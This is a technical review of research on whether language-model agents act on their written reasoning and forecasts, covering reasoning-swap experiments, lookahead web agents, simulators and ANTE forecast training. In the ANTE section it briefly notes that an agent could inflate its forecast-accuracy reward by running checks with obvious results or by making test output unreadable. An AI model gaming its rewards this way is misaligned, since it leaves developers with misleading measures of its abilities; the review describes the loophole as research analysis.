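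Turning reasoning off can change a model's policy as well as remove the text before its action. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning on deciding when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Without reasoning, the model spoke up at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning. It seems to follow a different policy in each mode, so comparing the modes can't isolate the effect of what the reasoning says.

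Mouseli and Moayedi's next experiment therefore varied the text before the command. They took 400 recorded prompts for each model and supplied different text each time. The table shows the share of attempts that were violations. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for whole episodes.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 47% | 40% |
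| Reasoning from another episode | 82% | 40% |
| Accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The dots gave the model as many extra tokens to compute with as its own reasoning did, but they hardly helped. Reasoning about another episode was fluent and on topic, but it didn't help per attempt either. The benefit must therefore depend on the content of the model's reasoning about the present case.

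The accurate table's failure is more surprising, because the table removed the need to keep track of anything. It led Qwen3-8B to issue 148 move commands instead of 79, and to check a file's lock 18 times instead of 155. Violations per attempt fell, but the total rose from 21 to 32. The table shows which files are locked, but it doesn't connect this to a choice of command. The model can make that connection when it reasons, for example by concluding that beta.log is locked and that it should move gamma.log instead. The mode may also play a part, since the researchers placed the table after an empty reasoning block.

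### Swapping the reasoning between two histories

The strongest evidence that the agent follows its written reasoning comes from an experiment in which researchers swapped the model's reasoning between paired histories. The two histories in each pair differed only in whether one file started out locked, and the model had written reasoning for both.

With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs and the unlocked file in 45. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the decision to move the file in at most two pairs. Qwen3.5-9B behaved much the same way.

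The models differed when an event had toggled the file's lock since the start. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, moving the currently locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 with its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs after the swap, compared with 7 before. Its own reasoning had already led it to avoid moving files whose lock had been toggled, whether or not they were currently locked, so the swap made little difference.

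In a smaller edit, the researchers reversed only the explicit statements about a file's lock, for example from "locked" to "unlocked", and left the rest of the reasoning unchanged. This changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair. In one case, Qwen3.5-9B's edited reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but kept the conclusion that the agent shouldn't touch it, and the agent left it alone. The agents seem to have followed the written plan rather than worked out a new one from the altered facts.

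But the model had already used the original lock value to write that plan, so the edit shows only that changing beliefs about locks has little effect once the plan is written. A forecast could similarly determine which plan an agent writes and then have no further influence. An experimenter who edited the forecast afterwards would wrongly conclude that it never mattered.

### Asking about the lock

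To find out what an agent believed, Mouseli and Moayedi stopped it before it issued a command, asked it whether a certain file was locked, and compared the probabilities of the two answers.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B answered almost perfectly (AUC 0.99) when a file's lock state hadn't changed since the history last stated it. When an odd number of toggles had made the stated value wrong, the AUC fell to 0.28, well below chance, because the model tended to give the outdated value. Letting the model reason first raised the AUC to 0.77 in these cases.

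Even accurate answers were a poor guide to what the agent would do. Like the agent that walked into walls, Qwen3-8B made moves that its own answers would have ruled out. When it acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 log-file violations involved files that the history had last described as locked and that no event had toggled since. The model answers almost perfectly when asked about such files.

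Another experiment suggests why. The researchers ran the model on a history in which a file was unlocked, and replaced some of the hidden states with those from a matching history in which it was locked. They mostly had to replace the hidden states at the words of the question to change the model's answer, but had to replace those at earlier points in the history to change its command. In the middle layers, the information behind the answer is therefore at the question's tokens, which are absent when the agent acts. Similarly, a model that correctly predicts a command's output when asked may have worked out the prediction in response to the question.

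### How reasoning can matter after the choice has settled

The two studies seem to conflict. In the grid, the preferred move settled long before it appeared in the text, which suggests that writing it down doesn't affect the choice. But in the file-lock task, changing the text changed the action.

The results are compatible because when a preference settles halfway through the reasoning, the first half can still shape it. In the grid, the model read or reconstructed the map in 68% of the sentences before commitment, compared with 29% afterwards. It probably used this early text to work out its position and options, and formed its preference along the way. In much of the later text, it checked or announced the result. The transplants and swaps also affected the early text, so they could change the action even if the announcement had no effect.

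Mendi and Bent's results fit this account. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about whether to speak up, probes could decode its decision only once the reasoning was under way. In a version trained to answer directly, probes could decode the decision at the end of the prompt.

Inserting later text can also change the action even if the original later text had no effect on it. A model that has settled on "up" may write another 500 tokens without changing its choice, but still switch if someone inserts a sentence recommending "left" among those tokens. Such a switch shows that the model uses late text, which is consistent with the timing result that its own late text usually doesn't change its choice.

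Reasoning also seems to help agents act on their correct judgements. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested models on tasks that all required a tool. It took the share of cases in which a model correctly judged that it needed a tool but failed to act, and subtracted the share in which it misjudged the need but still acted correctly. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for a version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly and 2.0 for the version that reasons first.

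The written reasoning may still be an incomplete account of the decision. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, propose a strict standard for models that control vehicles and robots. If someone edits a reasoning step, the action must change to match, and all information that affects the action must pass through the text. For example, if someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right" in the reasoning, the car must turn right even though the road ahead still favors going straight.

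The file-lock agents don't fully meet this standard, because the history still shifted the probability of a move when the reasoning stayed fixed. Foutter and colleagues also found signs that a driving model's reasoning doesn't fully determine the path it plans. They used 200 scenes to compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, and an annotator judged its reasoning. After the training, the model often planned a more accurate path even where its reasoning was no better or even worse.

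An agent may forecast a result without writing the forecast down. Similarly, Sun and colleagues probed models and found an internal judgement about whether they needed a tool, even when the models wrote no reasoning.

### Beliefs about the present and forecasts of results

Both studies mainly concern what an agent believes about the present. A forecast also requires a view of what an action will do, and in the grid study the researchers supplied this themselves, since the function T in the formula for R is the true rule of the game. If an agent moves towards the locked door because it wrongly expects to pass through without a key, it is acting on its forecast, but R counts the move as a failure to act on its beliefs. A low R also wouldn't show that the agent had predicted anything, since a purely reactive agent could make the same moves.

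The grid researchers' 38 questions include forecasts, such as whether the agent will hit a wall if it moves in a certain direction. But the researchers didn't change the model's forecasts to see whether its moves changed. In the file-lock task, the instructions state that moving a locked file fails, so the model's belief about whether a file is locked almost determines its forecast. Swapping the reasoning replaced that belief, any forecast and the plan together.

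No published experiment appears to have changed only a language-model agent's stated prediction of a tool's result and then measured its next action. The closest evidence comes from *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026), which studied robot policies that generate a representation of the future and use it to produce their actions. Even strong corruption of the content of these predicted futures changed the actions by less than 1% and hardly changed the success rate. Reversing the order of events changed the actions by about 2% in familiar conditions and 13% to 14% in unfamiliar ones, where success fell by 24% to 32%.

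The policies use their predicted futures, but mostly the order of events rather than the details. This is weaker evidence than a swap test would give, because a swap test would replace the forecast with a different but believable outcome, such as a cup falling instead of staying on the table. A policy might ignore a blurred picture of the future but respond to a clear picture of a different one. The robot's predicted future also describes its whole course of action, so it is hard to separate the forecast from a plan.

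*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) changed the written reasoning of another robot policy. Swapping the objects named in the instruction cut success to 11.5%. When the researchers kept the swapped instruction but inserted the reasoning written for the correct one, performance improved on all ten tasks. Their prediction that success would end up only 5 to 15 percentage points below its normal rate failed. Reasoning can therefore partly override an instruction, but the inserted text described what to do as well as what to expect.

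A direct test on a coding agent could start from a run in which the agent writes that a code change will break other tests. The researchers would change that sentence to say that the other tests will pass, leave the code and all earlier text unchanged, and let the agent continue. They would have to change the sentence before the agent writes its plan, or the plan may hide the effect, as it could have with the lock statements. The new prediction should also be in the agent's own words, so the researchers could have the agent rewrite the sentence until it predicts the opposite. They would need a control in which the agent rewrites the sentence without changing the prediction, because in the grid even a neutral remark sometimes changed the preferred move.

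## Does simulating the options first lead to better choices?

Developers can make an agent act on forecasts even if it doesn't form them on its own. The program that runs the agent can prompt a model to predict the result of each option, then choose the option with the best predicted result.

### The lookahead algorithm

At every turn, the program goes through four steps:

1. *Propose.* It samples several candidate actions from the agent's model.
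2. *Predict.* It asks a simulator what the environment would return after each one.
3. *Score.* It asks a judge how well each predicted result serves the task.
4. *Execute.* It carries out the candidate with the best score, reads the real result and starts again.

If the program samples *n* predictions *ô*₁, …, *ô*ₙ for each action and the judge gives each a score *V*, the chosen action is

*a*\* = the *a* with the highest (1/*n*) Σ *V*(*ô*ᵢ)

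One language model can propose actions, simulate their results and judge them, with a different prompt for each job. The program can also look further ahead by simulating several actions in a row, each starting from the page predicted for the previous one. The number of simulated steps is called the horizon. Whatever the horizon, the program executes only the first action and then plans again from the real result.

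In an invented example, a user asks for a flight to Lisbon that can be cancelled. The page offers a ticket for €89 with a "Buy now" button, a link to the fare rules, and a link back to the search form. The program samples three predictions for each click. The judge gives a score of 1 if the task looks complete, 0.5 if it is on track, and 0 if it has gone wrong.

| Click | Predicted results | Scores | Average |
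|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy now" | Twice a non-refundable ticket, once a refundable one | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |
| "Fare rules" | A panel with the cancellation terms | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| "Change search" | An empty form, once with a filter for flexible fares | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.17 |

The program clicks "Fare rules". A reactive agent might have clicked "Buy now", because that button completes most booking tasks, and the agent could not have undone the purchase.

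The example also shows a weakness in this scoring, which doesn't penalize a permanent mistake more than one the agent can correct. Reading the fare rules can't complete the task, so it can't score more than 0.5. If two of the three predictions had shown a refundable ticket, "Buy now" would have averaged 0.67, and the program would have bought the ticket even though the third prediction showed a non-refundable one.

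### The first web agents with lookahead

Two groups built web agents of this kind in late 2024. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) first tested whether models could predict the results of clicks. Given a web page and the correct next action, four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to choose which of two pages would follow. They were right 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing.

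The test supports a weaker claim than Chae and colleagues' conclusion that these models have no world model. The researchers chose a wrong page with similar wording from the same browsing session, so the models had to notice small differences between long texts. The AgentWorldBench scores also suggest that newer models predict web pages much better.

In a second test, the models picked the correct action from ten candidates 49% of the time on average. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53% to 73% when it also saw the page that each action would actually lead to. Accurate forecasts would therefore have helped it a lot, but even with perfect ones it chose wrongly more than a quarter of the time.

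The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as a simulator that describes only what a click would change on the page. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on websites modeled on real types of site, lookahead raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.8% to 16.6%.

An ablation on 200 of these tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, measured how much the predictions contributed. The agent completed 18.0% of tasks when the judge scored the candidate actions without predicted results, 17.5% with predictions from an untrained simulator, and 22.0% with predictions from the trained one. With full-page predictions, it completed 14.5%. The trained simulator's advantage over no simulator is eight tasks, which could partly be chance.

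Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built a similar system, WebDreamer. They were concerned with actions that an agent can't undo, such as placing an order or changing privacy settings. An agent can also explore by actually trying each option and returning to the earlier page, but this requires a website that the researchers can reset. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with different simulators, with GPT-4o scoring the predictions in every case.

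| Simulator | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reactive agent) | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.0 | 31.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Dreamer-7B (Qwen2-VL-7B after training) | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

The second and third benchmarks use live websites and have only about 100 tasks each, so the gain with GPT-4o on Mind2Web-Live amounts to five tasks. The comparison between simulators is more informative. The 7-billion-parameter simulator brought no gain on two of the three benchmarks before it was trained on 3.1 million web interactions, but did nearly as well as GPT-4o afterward.

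Gu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rank the candidate actions without simulating them. This did only slightly better than the reactive agent, so most of WebDreamer's gain seems to depend on writing out the predicted results. Real exploration with backtracking reached 26.2% on VisualWebArena, slightly better than WebDreamer, but took about four times as long. WebDreamer took two to three times as long as the reactive agent.

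### When errors cancel the benefit

Lookahead can repair a wrong choice, but it can also spoil a right one. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's first choice is right, *r* the chance that lookahead repairs a wrong choice, and *w* the chance that it spoils a right one. The change in the share of right choices is

(1 − *p*) · *r* − *p* · *w*

Suppose simulation corrects 40% of an agent's wrong choices (*r* = 0.4) and spoils 20% of its right ones (*w* = 0.2). An agent that is right half the time then gains 10 percentage points, while one that is right 90% of the time loses 14, because it has few wrong choices to correct and many right ones to spoil. Since the same simulator can help a weak agent and harm a strong one, we can't infer from the 2024 gains how lookahead would affect current agents.

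Chae and colleagues examined 50 of their simulator's errors. In 42% of them, the simulator predicted something that didn't exist, such as a product that the shop didn't sell. In another 26%, it was wrong about how the page worked, for example by predicting that a search would succeed when the agent hadn't deleted the old text from the search box. Both kinds of error can make a bad option look good. In a further 24%, the prediction was correct but too vague to help in choosing between options.

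Errors compound when the model simulates more steps. WebDreamer did best when it looked one step ahead, and its advantage shrank at two and three steps. Gu and colleagues found that the model made up helpful next actions that wouldn't have been available on the predicted page. Every option then seemed to lead towards the goal, so the scores no longer showed which was better.

Longer lookahead can work if the simulator has the right facts. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026) let an agent play the same text environment repeatedly. After each episode, the model writes down short facts, such as the position of a hole in a frozen lake. It keeps a fact if that fact would have made its predictions for the episode more accurate. To choose each move, it then simulates up to three steps ahead with up to four options at each step, which can take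 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 simulated steps.

On the frozen lake, this agent's average total reward was 31.8, compared with 20.2 for an agent that used the facts without lookahead and −265 for a reactive agent with neither. Two other search methods that didn't learn such facts scored −56 and −83. The agent can't see where the holes are, and simulation alone can't reveal them. The facts therefore explain most of the gain on the lake, and the confidence intervals with and without lookahead overlap. Lookahead added more in three household tasks from ALFWorld. In one, the agent scored 21.3 with facts and lookahead, 4.7 with facts alone, and 12.6 with neither.

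### Agents that may consult a simulator

In the systems described so far, the program runs the simulation whether or not the agent's model would have asked for it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose at each turn whether to act or to try an action in a simulator first. They tested nine models that accept images, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The agents had to cross a frozen lake, find objects in a house, control a robot arm and play Sokoban. For these tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment with the same rules, so poor simulation can't explain the results.

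The agents varied widely in how often they used the simulator. Averaged over all four tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B used it in 7% of episodes, GPT-5 in 21% and Llama 4 Maverick in 99.6%. On single tasks, some rates were at or near zero. Average rates fell below 1% only in a separate test with questions about pictures, where five of the nine models almost never used the simulator. The simulator in that test was a video generator, and many of the questions could be answered by looking at the picture, so ignoring the simulator was often sensible.

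Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six of the nine agents by 4 to 8 percentage points. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini gained one or two points. Qian and colleagues report that agents misused about 15% of the predictions. Some agents simulated repeatedly without acting. Others simulated only the action they already favoured and took a plausible result as confirmation, even though comparing several actions could have revealed a better one.

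The success rates are weaker evidence than they look. Qwen2.5-VL-72B consulted the simulator in only 0.3% of the house-navigation episodes, yet 31% of all the episodes ended differently when it had access to the simulator than when it didn't. About half of these changed from failure to success and half from success to failure. Simulation can't have caused more than a few of the changes. The rest probably came from the longer instructions that described the simulator, or from ordinary variation between runs.

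When Qian and colleagues told the agents to simulate before every action, all nine did worse. GPT-5 fell from 47% to 38%, and GPT-4o-mini from 27% to 4%. But each episode had a 15-turn limit, and simulations appear to have counted towards it. GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in 14.4 turns, which left about two turns for real actions. Much of the decline may therefore have come from running out of turns. Agents also succeeded less often in episodes with more simulator calls, but hard episodes probably cause both the extra calls and the failures.

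### Predictions and warnings

A program can also supply a forecast without the agent requesting one or comparing options. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and trained a separate predictor from Qwen3.5-27B. The agent proposes an action, the predictor comments on its consequences, and the agent keeps or changes the action.

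The researchers compared several kinds of predictor output. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in the simulated laboratory ScienceWorld and on the 165 web tasks of WebArena-Lite.

| What the predictor writes | ScienceWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.6 | 72.7 |
| The next observation | 58.5 | 73.1 |
| What will happen up to the next subgoal | 66.7 | 74.1 |
| What will happen up to the end of the task | 65.6 | 71.1 |
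| Warnings only | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| Warnings only, after reinforcement learning | 78.9 | 80.4 |

Predicting the next observation, the kind of forecast this report mainly covers, helped least in ScienceWorld and made almost no difference on the web tasks. Chae and colleagues had found something similar in WebArena's map tasks, where GPT-4o-mini completed 11.6% unaided, 13.4% when it could revise an action after seeing its predicted result, and 22.3% when the program compared the predicted results of several actions. A forecast for one action can reveal a problem, but it doesn't show whether another action would be better.

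In Wang and colleagues' comparison of forecasts, the agent kept its original action at 75% to 84% of steps. It may have ignored some useful forecasts, but often its first choice was probably right. The agent changed its action more often when the forecast warned that the action would fail or achieve nothing. Such warnings made up 76.8% of the forecasts followed by a change of action, compared with 29.0% of those followed by no change. When the researchers passed on only the warnings, the agent changed its action after 37% of them in ScienceWorld and 46% on the web tasks. Some of these changes may have come from asking the agent twice, since even a neutral remark sometimes changed the preferred move in the grid study.

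These findings led to the final system, which stays silent unless it expects a failure. In the formula above, this silence reduces *w*, the chance of turning a right choice into a wrong one. To train the predictor, another model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, marked where the failed ones went wrong, and wrote a warning for each of those points. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the predictor when the agent completed its task.

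The final gain of 24.3 points in ScienceWorld is large, but forecasting may account for only part of it. The warnings also include advice on how to avoid the predicted failure. The reinforcement learning rewarded task success rather than forecast accuracy, so a false warning that happened to help the agent succeed would have received the same reward as a true one. Showing the agent a successful attempt at a similar task, with no forecast, already raised its ScienceWorld score to 70.2%.

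### Causes and regularities

A simulator can also fail because it has learned what usually follows an action instead of what the action causes. Suppose a shop's records show that an order usually ships soon after staff update its payment details. Staff may make these updates only when the item is in stock, which would explain both the update and the shipment. A simulator trained on the records would predict a shipment whenever an agent updates the payment details, even if the item is out of stock.

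Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, a paper for a conference in May 2027, prove that more data of the same kind can't remove this error. In the simplest version of their model, the extra squared error is

(γ · μ)²

Here γ is how strongly the hidden cause affects the result, and μ is the error in the simulator's estimate of the hidden cause when the agent chooses the action itself. In an artificial system, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the ordinary predictor's error from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a predictor with access to the true causes stayed at 0.040.

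This problem may be less common for language-model agents than the proof suggests. An agent chooses its action from the text in its history, plus some randomness. If the simulator is trained on agents' transcripts and has the same complete history, no hidden cause can influence both the action and the result. The problem remains when the simulator has less information than the agent had, or when the records come from people who knew things that the records leave out.

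Song and Cai also tested agents on ALFWorld and on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Their full system learns which parts of the environment affect one another. It then checks each proposed action for missing prerequisites, predicts its effects, sends the action back for revision if it finds a conflict, and compares the result with the prediction. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

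| What the agent receives | ALFWorld | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Predictor of usual sequences | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| The true causal structure | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| The full system | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

Most of the shop and airline figures in the first three rows are exact multiples of 1/21, which suggests that some of these tests had only 21 tasks, each worth almost five points. Song and Cai describe results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings. In the ALFWorld test, which had 134 tasks, knowing the true causal structure helped the agent complete just one more task than having no predictor, while the full system added about ten.

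The agents may have had trouble applying what they were told. In one customer-service test, an agent given the true causal structure completed 45% of its tasks. With the same causal information, it completed 75% when the researchers also highlighted the current goal. Similarly, in the file-lock task, an accurate table of locks helped much less than the model's own reasoning about which command to choose.

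### The program's forecasts and the agent's own

WebDreamer would pass the swap test. If someone exchanged the predicted results of "Buy now" and "Fare rules", their scores would swap and the program would click the other button. The forecasts guide the action because the program is written to pick the highest score. The agent's model only proposes the candidates, and may not consider their results when it does. If every candidate is bad, lookahead can only pick the least bad one. *World Model Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) addresses this by having the agent's model consult the simulator before it proposes actions, but the developers built in that step too.

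In the pitfall system, the model decides what to do with the forecast. When it changes its action after a warning, that is evidence that a supplied forecast can influence it, but another model made the forecast. The study by Qian and colleagues comes closest to testing whether agents seek forecasts unprompted, because using the simulator was optional. However, we can't determine from the number of calls whether an agent that rarely uses the simulator is purely reactive or has already predicted the result and doesn't need it.

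WebDreamer offers some indirect evidence about ordinary agents. GPT-4o supplied the actions, predictions and scores, so the program added no knowledge that the model lacked. Asking for the predictions separately still improved results by 5 to 11 percentage points, which suggests that GPT-4o left some of its ability to predict results unused when it acted reactively. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation, although ranking the actions without predictions helped only slightly. Unlike many newer models, GPT-4o also didn't reason at length before acting, and a model that does may already compare some predicted results in its own text.

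## Does training agents to predict results improve what they do, and is prediction the reason?

Developers can train a model to predict the results of its actions, in the hope that it will then choose better actions without a program requesting forecasts at every turn. Several groups tried this in 2025 and 2026, and their agents completed more tasks. It is harder to tell whether better prediction was the reason, because extra training also changes how a model formats its answers, how long it reasons and how often it repeats itself.

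### Four training recipes

In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), Yu and colleagues show a model the history and an agent's next action, and ask it to predict the observation that follows. Another model turns the prediction and the real observation into embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning. The prediction earns a reward of 1 if the cosine similarity of the two vectors is above 0.8, and 0 otherwise. The model writes several predictions for each action, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more probable. Although nothing in the training rewarded completing tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct afterwards completed 32.6% of its household tasks in ALFWorld, up from 13.0%. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, an audit of such methods.

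*ECHO* (2026), by Shrivastava and colleagues, keeps the usual reinforcement learning on whole tasks and adds a loss for predicting the terminal's real output, which agent training normally leaves out. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that this doubled pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, but only to 5.2% for an agent based on Qwen3-8B and 10.8% for one based on Qwen3-14B. Ge and colleagues reimplemented the method with the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Their version solved 21.4% of the tasks, compared with 18.0% for an agent whose reinforcement learning used only task success, a difference of about three tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because the second agent had also gone through supervised training first.

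DyMo, by Guo and colleagues (2025), trains a model both to write function calls and to predict the state that follows each call. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites DyMo as evidence that learning to predict the next state improves agents' performance on interactive tasks.

The Qwen team also tried its own simulator training as a warm-up for agents. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to predict single observations, with no tool calls, then ran it as an agent without further training. Its scores rose on all seven benchmarks tested, for example from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Verified. On BFCL v4, a test of function calling that the simulator training didn't cover, its score rose from 62.3 to 71.3. The team concludes that the model learned to simulate the environment's response before acting.

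This experiment compares the model only with itself before the warm-up. Other figures in *Qwen-AgentWorld* suggest that almost any reinforcement learning might have helped. The warm-up started from an internal checkpoint that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, and it raised the checkpoint's score on Claw-Eval, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, from 53.6 to 64.9. But the regular version of the same model scores 65.4 without the warm-up. On QwenClawBench, a similar benchmark, the warmed-up checkpoint scores 49.4 and the regular version 47.9. If the regular version went through ordinary reinforcement learning, as seems likely, the warm-up mostly brought the checkpoint to a level that other training also reaches.

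### An agent that forecasts before every command

Ge and colleagues published ANTE in October 2026. The name stands for "Anticipate, Then Execute", and the method trains a coding agent's forecasts and actions together. Before every tool call, the agent reasons and then writes a short block with three parts:

- a one-sentence summary of what it has established and what is still broken;
- a forecast of whether the check it is about to run will pass, and whether the command will finish without an error;
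- a decision to *trust* the forecast or to *abstain*.

A program then compares the forecast with the real result. Trusting a forecast means standing by it, so the agent can also trust a forecast of failure.

On repository tasks, the agent forecasts "pass" or "fail" only when it runs a check, such as a test or a script that reproduces the bug. For an edit, it writes "NA" and forecasts only whether the command will run. Checks made up 21% of the steps in the recorded runs that Ge and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Their motivating example is an edit that fixes one test and breaks others, but the forecast for such an edit doesn't cover the broken tests. The agent can predict them in its free reasoning or, after making the edit, in its forecast for the next test run.

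In the first stage of training, the model imitates 12,500 successful runs by stronger models. A program fills in most of the forecasts in these runs from what actually happened, so the model also learns from forecasts that nobody could have made in advance. In the second stage, the model makes eight attempts at each task and learns from its own results. It earns a reward for solving the task, and a separate loss trains the forecast tokens on the real outcome. Whenever the program can read the result of a check, the trust decision also earns a small reward or penalty:

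| Decision | Forecast | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | right, and the command ran cleanly | +0.05 |
| Trust | wrong | −0.0625 |
| Abstain | either | −0.02 |

If the forecast is right with probability *q* and the command runs cleanly, trusting earns an average reward of 0.05*q* − 0.0625(1 − *q*). This is better than abstaining whenever *q* is above 0.38. The agent therefore does best to trust some forecasts that are more likely wrong than right, so its "trust" is a weak sign of confidence.

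Ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind gives every step of an attempt the same credit. Ge and colleagues describe an attempt in which the agent broke two tests at step 30 and removed the faulty code at step 41. The attempt succeeded, so both steps would have received equal credit. ANTE adds an adjustment to steps where the agent ran a check:

adjustment = *W* − ½(*V* + *Q*)

*W* is the sum of the trust rewards from this step to the end of the attempt. *V* is the average *W* of all steps with the same forecast, across all attempts at the task. *Q* is the average *W* of those steps that also had the same trust decision. In a worked example, the agent correctly trusts a forecast of failure (+0.05) and later abstains once (−0.02), so *W* is 0.03. With *V* = −0.019 and *Q* = 0.009, the adjustment is 0.035. ANTE rescales this number and adds it to the credit for the whole attempt.

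The adjustment depends on how accurate the agent's forecasts are, and only indirectly on whether an action helped the repair. Accurate forecasts and successful repairs probably go together, because an agent whose repair works can correctly forecast a series of clean passes.

During reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter agent's accuracy at forecasting check results rose from 44% to 69%. In the fine-tuning runs, about 53% of readable test results appear to have been failures, so 69% is probably better than always guessing the more common result. But the mix of results changes as the agent learns to solve more tasks. The agent also chooses which checks to run, so it could raise its accuracy by running ones with obvious results. To close one such loophole, Ge and colleagues give no trust reward for correctly forecasting "NA", since an agent can always make a test's output unreadable.

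The agent's forecast of whether its finished repair solves the task is more clearly informative. It was right 73.2% of the time, compared with about 57% for always predicting success. However, the agent has usually seen its own test results before it makes this forecast.

### Which parts of ANTE help?

To separate the effects, Ge and colleagues trained agents with different parts of the block and put all of them through reinforcement learning. These are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks they solved:

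| Agent | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and tool calls only | 24.4 | 41.8 | 51.0 |
| With a written summary | 25.2 | 43.4 | 52.4 |
| With a summary, forecast and trust decision | 25.4 | 43.6 | 54.2 |
| With step-level credit as well (full ANTE) | 27.2 | 46.2 | 57.2 |

At 32 billion parameters, full ANTE solved 31 more of the 500 tasks than the agent without forecasts (6.2 percentage points). Repeated evaluations varied by about one point, so the difference is larger than the noise in testing. But each figure comes from a single trained model, and a second training run might have given a different gap.

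The summary, which covers only the past and present, accounts for 1.4 of the 6.2 points gained. Adding forecasts and the loss on their accuracy brought another 1.8 points, but only 0.2 points, or one task in 500, in the two smaller models. The trust rewards and step-level credit, which Ge and colleagues added together, brought 1.8 to 3.0 points. On command-line tasks with the 9-billion-parameter model, adding forecasts to the summary improved results on two benchmarks and worsened them on a third.

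The summary agent is also a fairer comparison for the forecasting agent than the plain agent is. The summary and forecasting agents are both told to rerun the relevant tests after their last edit, a rule that could help an agent whether or not it predicts anything. The plain agent's prompt appears to lack this rule.

Before reinforcement learning, writing forecasts did not consistently help the models solve tasks. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 46.4% of tasks with the forecasting protocol and 48.8% without it, while the protocol raised the smaller models' scores by 1.2 and 2.6 points. Ge and colleagues don't report this comparison after reinforcement learning, when forecasts were more accurate. If the fully trained agent did equally well without writing forecasts, the training would have improved its choices in some other way.

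They also tested the 32-billion-parameter agent on eleven reasoning benchmarks, most of them unrelated to coding agents. ANTE scored 6.2 points higher than the plain agent on average, which they take as evidence that foresight transfers. But the gains were small on two tests of predicting what code will output (1.8 and 2.8 points) and much larger on science questions (10.4) and competition mathematics (16.7, or five problems out of 30). Scores on the code tests were already high, which left less room to improve. Still, better prediction of results seems an unlikely explanation for the larger gains in science and mathematics, where there is no environment to predict.

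### When a better forecast guarantees a better choice

Ge and colleagues prove that accurate forecasts limit how badly an agent can choose, provided that it does choose by its forecasts. Suppose it has several options. Option *k* leads to results with true probabilities *p*ₖ, and the agent's forecast gives them probabilities *q*ₖ. Each result has a value between 0 and *U*. The agent picks the option with the highest expected value according to its forecasts. Its regret is the true expected value of the best option minus that of the chosen one, and it satisfies

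regret ≤ *U* · ( √(δ_best / 2) + √(δ_chosen / 2) )

Here δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of an option's forecast from the truth. It is zero for a perfect forecast and large when the forecast gives little probability to results that often occur.

The bound holds because the agent can pick the wrong option only by overrating it, underrating the best one, or both, so its regret is at most the sum of these two errors in value. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits each error to *U*√(δ/2).

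In an invented example, a result is worth 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise:

| Repair | True chance of passing | Forecast | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.082 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.081 |

The agent chooses B and loses 0.3 in expected value, which is within the bound of 0.40. If both values of δ fell to 0.01, the bound would fall to 0.14, and the agent could no longer choose B when A is 0.3 better.

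The proof sets only an upper limit, so better forecasts don't always improve the agent's choice. An agent that already ranks its options correctly gains nothing from more accurate forecasts. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that writes a forecast but chooses its action some other way.

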